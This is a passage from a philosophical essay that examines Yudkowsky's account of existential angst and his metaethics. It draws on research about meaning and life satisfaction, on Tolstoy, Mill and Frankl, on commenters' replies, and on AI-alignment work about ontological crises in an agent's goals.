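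These are comparisons between countries, and what holds for countries may not hold for the people in them. *Mind the level* criticises Oishi and Diener for overlooking this. In their data, more religious countries are less satisfied with life (a correlation of −0.50), but other research finds that religious individuals are more satisfied. Suicide is more common in richer countries but also in poorer neighbourhoods, and low social status is a cause of depression. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of earlier findings, reports that individuals who find life meaningful tend to be more satisfied. Across countries, however, the correlation between meaning and satisfaction is −0.33.

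So a poor person may still be more likely than a rich neighbour to find life meaningless. But the national figures rule out poverty having this effect everywhere, regardless of what else people have in their lives.

Oishi and Diener found that people in poor countries reported more meaning partly because they were more religious, even after accounting for education, fertility and individualism. *National religiosity eases the psychological burden of poverty* (Berkessel, Gebauer and colleagues, 2021) also links a country's religiosity to how hard poverty is to bear.

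This finding could support Yudkowsky's view, because a poor person in a religious society is less likely to hear that life is meaningless. But it also suggests that beliefs about the universe have more influence than he allows. If religion makes a hard life feel meaningful, losing it might make that life feel meaningless even if nothing else changes. To test this, researchers could compare people who lose their faith but keep their friends and family with people who lose their faith and those relationships.

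The figures for rich countries support Yudkowsky's view more clearly. People there report less meaning but are more satisfied. The same caution about national averages applies, but this suggests that people can be reasonably content without a strong sense of purpose. If so, a lack of purpose is not enough to explain why someone is miserable.

### Low felt meaning and philosophical explanations

The questionnaires measure how meaningful people find their own lives, whereas the person in Yudkowsky's post has a theory about why they are unhappy. A low score for felt meaning is therefore not the same as existential angst. A happily married physicist might believe that the universe has no purpose and still rate their own life 7 out of 7 for meaning. Someone else might score 1 after a divorce and correctly blame the divorce. Neither has made the mistake Yudkowsky describes, and the questionnaires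 would not detect it if they had.

None of these researchers asked people why they were unhappy and then checked the answer, so none tested the post's main claim directly. The exclusion experiments make it plausible that ordinary trouble can make life feel less meaningful, which is the first step in that claim. No experiment here supports the next step, from that feeling to a bleak philosophy, and the studies don't show how many people take it.

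A direct test would need people who blame their unhappiness on life being meaningless. Researchers could treat half of them for depression or loneliness immediately, have the other half wait, and ask everyone separately about their mood and whether they think life is meaningless. If the treated people felt better but kept the belief, then it had not been causing their misery or being sustained by it.

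## When the trouble really is philosophical

Some people might get the treatment, the friends and the better marriage, and still suffer because the universe looks empty. In *Existential Angst Factory*, Yudkowsky accepts that their unhappiness could be philosophical if they meet a long list of conditions, from a loving relationship to a cryonics contract. He thinks perhaps only a very long discussion of how morality fits into a reductionist universe could resolve their problem, and the rest of his series provides that discussion.

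A few readers put themselves in this group. One claimed to meet every condition except cryonics, which they were considering. Another wrote that they felt a sense of meaninglessness at unpredictable moments, more often exciting ones, such as watching a sunrise or hearing the climax of a piece of music. It usually passed quickly, and they didn't think they were depressed. This fits poorly with Ferriss's idea that excitement cures everything, and also with Yudkowsky's main account, since this reader isn't constantly unhappy and looking for something to blame.

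### Tolstoy, Mill and Frankl

Leo Tolstoy came close to meeting the conditions. *A Confession*, which he wrote around 1880, describes a crisis that began when he was not yet fifty. He had a loving wife, children, a large estate and fame as a novelist. He could keep up with the peasants at mowing and work at his desk for eight hours or more at a stretch. Yet he hid a rope from himself so that he wouldn't hang himself, and he stopped going out with a gun. The answer he found in the sciences was that he was a chance, temporary collection of particles, which is more or less Yudkowsky's dance of atoms.

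He fails two of the conditions. He had no protection from death, and he kept asking whether his life had any meaning that death would not destroy. He had also stopped believing that his work did any good. But this second failure shows a flaw in the list, because anyone sincerely convinced that nothing has value cannot believe they are doing good, and so automatically fails that condition.

Tolstoy recovered by turning to the faith of the peasants, which gave his life a meaning and also took away the finality of death. Since it dealt with both problems, we can't tell from his recovery which one had made him miserable.

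John Stuart Mill's case supports Yudkowsky better. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill says that in 1826, aged twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for happened at once, and had to admit that he wouldn't. He had a steady post at the East India Company and work he thought would improve the world, but no loving relationship. He says that if he had loved anyone enough to need to confide in them, he would not have been in that state. He first felt relief when he cried over a passage in a French writer's memoirs, and later found more in Wordsworth's poems.

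Part of Mill's trouble was philosophical, however. When the depression returned in later years, he was oppressed by the thought that circumstances had formed his character and that he was helpless to change it. He overcame this by reasoning that the word "necessity" had misled him and that a person's own desires are among the causes that shape their character. He still believed in cause and effect, but no longer concluded that he was helpless. By Mill's account this argument lifted his mood, which Russell held that arguments can't do. It is roughly the kind of cure that Yudkowsky's series offers.

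The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps, held in *Man's Search for Meaning* that despair over whether life is worth living need not be an illness. He worried that doctors who mistook it for one would suppress it with tranquillisers, which is a useful caution to set against Yudkowsky's addendum about medication. But one of Frankl's cases fits Yudkowsky's argument well. An American diplomat had spent five years with an analyst who traced his discontent to his father. Frankl concluded that he was in the wrong career, and the man changed jobs and was content. Both writers would have told him to leave, though Frankl saw the problem as a frustrated search for meaning and Yudkowsky would presumably see it as a bad job.

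### The stone tablet and the line of retreat

Yudkowsky's answer to people whose unhappiness really is philosophical begins in *The Moral Void* (2008). Yudkowsky imagines that the moral truth is written on a stone tablet somewhere in the universe, and that the tablet reads "Pain Is Good". He asks what readers would have wished it to say instead, and suggests that maybe they should just do that. Someone who would disobey the tablet was never relying on it. And if they would refuse its command to hurt people, it is hard to see why they should stop helping people because the tablet is blank.

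His usual example is a child stuck on train tracks. He expects that most readers would drag the child off even if they had no moral justification. He contrasts this with spreading one's genes, which some people take to be the real basis of morality. The day before, he had asked readers what they would do without morality, and nobody said they would try to maximise their reproductive fitness.

He also cites an experiment by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, who in 1966 gave 1,066 schoolchildren the Bible's account of Joshua destroying Jericho and everyone in it. 66% of them approved of what Joshua did. Tamarin gave another 168 children the same story with a Chinese "General Lin" in Joshua's place, and only 7% approved. Yudkowsky concludes that belief in an outside authority can switch off people's ordinary decency. Loyalty may explain some of the difference, since children in Israel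 had reasons other than God to side with the Israelites.

In *Changing Your Metaethics* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he began this way. People get attached to a theory of what makes killing wrong and insist that if it fails, nothing would stop anyone from killing, so they can't examine it calmly. A line of retreat is a thought prepared in advance that lets them give up the theory without losing what they care about. The most important one is that they could pull the child off the tracks even without the theory.

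Other posts offer lines of retreat for more specific fears. Even if evolution produced love, people can still judge love by what it is, and judging it by its origin would be the genetic fallacy. If no moral argument can persuade every possible mind, that isn't a weakness peculiar to morality, since no argument of any kind can persuade a rock. And if morality is computed inside our heads, we can still be wrong about what is right. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 computes a fact about numbers, even though its output depends on what happens inside it. Yudkowsky lists *Existential Angst Factory* as the last of these posts.

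All this helps someone who is afraid that they would stop caring, but it does less for someone who already has. Tolstoy complained that he no longer knew why he should educate his son or run his estate, and telling him that he could do so anyway would not have answered him. A commenter raised a different worry, that a society that drops its account of morality might not be able to pass the morals on. Adults who give up the account keep the habits it taught them, but their children may see no reason to learn them.

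### What "should" stands for

*The Meaning of Right* sets out the theory, again using the example of the child on the tracks. Suppose that pressing a button pulls a string, which flips a switch, which stops the train. If we should save the child, then we should flip the switch, so we should pull the string, and so we should press the button. "Should" carries back from an effect to its causes, so anyone who doubts that we should press the button can ask what pressing it leads to.

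The questions eventually come to why the child should live. Someone might answer that the child could grow up to be a great scientist, but we can ask "why" again. Yudkowsky therefore briefly stops asking what is right and asks what a brain is doing when it labels something right.

He imagines a simple machine built to save children. It searches forward from its possible actions and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. If this machine used the word "should", the word would mean "leads to the child living". When the plan is to press a button, it is a fact that pressing it saves the child, even though the marks exist only in the machine's records and not on the button.

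For a human being, "should" stands for a far larger computation. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more, including the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Nobody can write it all down. Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to this computation, not to whatever someone happens to want at the time. So if he swallowed a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, although he might do it.

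Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain how something can be true without being a physical property. In his example, a person's brain automatically notices the remainder when they divide a group of objects by five. Seventeen apples would look "2-ish" to this person, just as two apples would. No instrument could find the 2 in the apples, but it is still true that the remainder is 2, not 3.

Someone who expected to find value labels attached to the world, and learns that there are none, may conclude that everything is worthless. Yudkowsky says this confuses a missing label with a label that reads zero. A patient whose chart shows no temperature doesn't have a temperature of zero. He adds that even a zero would not be an instruction to wear black and write gloomy poetry. The first point is a good objection to a common form of nihilism, which rests on the inference from "the universe doesn't care"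 to "it doesn't matter". It doesn't show that it is unreasonable to be sorry the labels are missing.

### Does it add up to moral normality?

Yudkowsky claims of his theory that it "all really does add up to moral normality". People who accept it should keep the same morals and the same moral arguments as before. They should still save a child's life, and for the same reasons. The theory won't settle their disagreements about hard cases, so they will have to argue those out as before.

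Yudkowsky admits that he can't satisfy some hopes, including those for a perfectly reliable moral system, a source of morality outside humanity, and arguments that would move every possible mind. For example, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not care about the child, and no argument would change that.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, reports that friends who believe in an objective moral truth often say they would behave quite differently without it. They would stop trying to make their principles consistent, and they would be much less interested in helping others. These predictions may be wrong, but if they are right, accepting anti-realism would change how these friends live, and Yudkowsky's claim is false of them.

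Carlsmith also describes a problem for views on which the right answer is whatever we would conclude after enough reflection. On these views, moral inquiry resembles drawing a map of a place that doesn't exist. If the inquiry settled on "maximize bricks!", that would become the right answer. Yudkowsky can reply that the computation is already fixed, so reflection can go wrong, as it would after the pill. But he also includes in the computation our responses to arguments we have never heard, though only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". His reply is therefore convincing for the child on the tracks, but less so for questions on which people's responses might depend on which argument they heard first.

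### Whether our own values are arbitrary too

One reader of *The Moral Void* said that if the tablet called pain good, they would obey it and conclude that their intuition was wrong. They didn't think they could write their own tablet instead, because a psychopath could do the same. Another reader answered that psychopaths are bad because they hurt people, not because they construct their own moral philosophies. That answer is right if hurting people is bad, but the first reader wanted to know what makes it bad, besides how our brains happen to work.

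Yudkowsky replies, as he did to his younger self, that people can criticise their moral feelings only by relying on other moral feelings. He gives a similar answer to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that whatever we say goodness is, we can still sensibly ask whether that thing is good. Yudkowsky thinks that asking whether the big computation is right means asking whether it agrees with itself, like asking why 4 equals 4. The question seems open only because nobody can see the whole computation written out.

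In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2013) criticized a later version of the theory, in which Yudkowsky wrote that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". He objected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without acknowledging it, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Logic needs starting points, and Pigliucci thought those of morality come from the biology of social animals. A commenter thought the two men disagreed less than this suggests, because Yudkowsky could agree that biology explains why humans care about one computation and not another.

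The commenter is probably right, but if so, the charge of arbitrariness is partly true. Creatures with different brains would care about something else, and neither side could show the other that it was mistaken. Yudkowsky accepts this. It is a loss for someone who wanted "children should be safe" to be true regardless of what any creature cares about, but not for someone who just wanted children to be safe.

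### The lamp and the window

A long comment exchange on *Existential Angst Factory* concerns a reader of the second kind. A commenter named Jack argued that lasting nihilism is a by-product of unhappiness, except in people with unusual brains. Jack had once attributed such nihilism to serious thought, but noticed after several swings between happiness and unhappiness that it came and went with mood.

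The other commenter said they almost constantly felt the lack of an outside justification for their values. Jack took this to mean justification by some fact that isn't about human psychology. Someone who writes music because God wants it would have such a justification, but someone who writes it out of love for music, or because society expects talented people to, would not. The commenter agreed, and said they were not depressed but expected to be if they stopped believing in such a justification.

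To check their understanding, the commenter imagined someone sitting in a room and worrying that it would go dark if they closed the curtains. Jack was telling that person that the light had been coming from a table lamp all along. The commenter was still very sad that there was no sun. Then they went to lunch, because being that sad usually meant their blood sugar was low, and came back feeling fine.

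The lunch example seems to support Jack, though the commenter said they had meant it partly as irony. They then made the better argument that beliefs affect feelings as well as the other way round. If they believe their life's purpose depends on objective value, and then conclude that there is none, they will be unhappy without being ill. Jack's experience shows that a low mood can produce nihilism, but it doesn't rule out the reverse. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that if there were no objective truths about what we have reason to do, he would have wasted much of his life. He had spent decades looking for those truths, so this was a reasonable thing to think and no sign of depression.

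The commenter then asked separately whether their sense of purpose really needs objective value and whether objective value exists. If the answer is yes to the first and no to the second, they can't have both true beliefs and a sense of purpose. On the first question, Yudkowsky asks in *The Meaning of Right* why anyone would even want a source of morality outside humanity, since following it would still be their own decision. That might persuade someone that they never needed the sun. Another reader asked whether everyone's lamps together make a sun that we all share, but a person who wants something beyond human beings probably wouldn't be satisfied with something made up of human beings.

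People do sometimes stop needing the universe to have a meaning. One LessWrong commenter described becoming sad and seeing no point in existing, then realising after about two weeks that they had just stopped believing the universe has a meaning. They decided that they cared about things simply because they were built to care, and found this better than their earlier belief. If they are right about the cause, their unhappiness came from a philosophical problem and was relieved by a philosophical answer.

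### Refusing a perfect virtual life

Another reader tried to show that existential angst is about something real with a thought experiment. People are offered the chance to spend the rest of their lives in a virtual world where they are never poor, fat or lonely and have unlimited virtual heroin that does no harm. If life has no meaning to miss, every reasonable person should accept, but the reader expected many to refuse.

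A commenter called Eneasz replied that besides happiness, people want particular things to be true, such as their children being healthy, and that believing these things inside a machine isn't enough. The reader answered that our friends and children could enter the machine too. Every problem Yudkowsky mentions would then be gone, and if the offer still didn't appeal, something else must be missing.

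People who would refuse a pleasure machine probably want something besides pleasure, but it needn't be a purpose in the universe. They may want to know the truth or to help strangers outside the machine, and they could refuse it without feeling any angst about atoms. Yudkowsky's computation has room for such wants, since it covers much more than happiness. So the objection works against anyone who thinks pleasure is all people care about, though at least one reader said they would enter such a machine without hesitation.

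### Goals that refer to something that isn't there

The person in Yudkowsky's exception has learned that the world lacks something they cared about. AI researchers have studied an abstract version of this problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a machine whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the machine replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer make sense. For example, a machine might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic, or don't appear at all, the goal no longer specifies what to aim for.

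de Blanc proposes to translate the goal. The old goal is a function U that gives each state of the old model a score. He looks for a second function, φ, that takes each state of the new model and says which old states it most resembles, as a set of probabilities. Applying φ and then U gives every new state a score. To choose φ, he searches for the translation that makes each model as good as possible at predicting what the other predicts.

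De Blanc tried this on a machine whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its first model of the corridor has four places, and its new one has five. The best translation found in ten runs matched the two ends exactly and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle ones. The goal therefore remained the right-hand end, as one would hope. But this is an easy case, because both models contain a right-hand end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also says that humans face such crises and that somebody should find out how they resolve them.

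In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), which links to Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house. A prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal was about coins and its new model contains only particles. Dai suggests that human values are in a similar position. We picture a world of ourselves, other people and dumb matter, in which pain is a sort of label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. We avoid crashing by keeping the everyday picture and consulting physics only when we need it.

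Dai doubts that this can work forever, for example in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds, and asks whether we should be so sure that everything must add up to moral normality. Many people dislike arbitrary morals and would accept a translation of their values only if it followed some principle. But evolution assembled our picture of the world piecemeal, and there may be no principled translation. That would leave us with "legitimate feelings of 'existential angst' and nihilism". Dai adds that one could still call these feelings premature, since nobody has shown that the problem can't be solved.

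A commenter replied that our everyday picture already depends on the physical world, so we can value an arrangement of particles by working out which everyday picture it corresponds to and valuing that. This is the same method as de Blanc's, and it should work for the child on the tracks, because a child is an arrangement of particles even if "child" isn't a term in physics. Another commenter saw a harder problem when part of the old picture turns out not to exist. For example, if the universe has no purpose written into it, no arrangement of particles corresponds to that purpose, so there is nothing to translate.

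Losing faith in God seems to be the obvious human example, and LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* presents it as one. Dai disagrees because a world of people and matter is just the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. That is true of the believer's model, but however small the change in the model, a believer who lived mainly to please God now has the same problem as the robot, a goal that refers to nothing.

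Free will may be another example. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that we ordinarily think of a person's will as an uncaused cause. We say that someone has been manipulated when their action traces back to another person's will instead of their own. But every decision has earlier causes, such as the hormones an empty stomach releases. Byrnes wants to build AIs that don't manipulate people, and his current guess is that manipulation can't be defined exactly within an accurate model of the world, or at least not in a way that would help him. Mill worried about much the same problem in the 1820s, and was content once he could count his own desires among the causes of his character. That answer was enough for Mill to live by, but it doesn't tell Byrnes how an AI should distinguish advice from manipulation.
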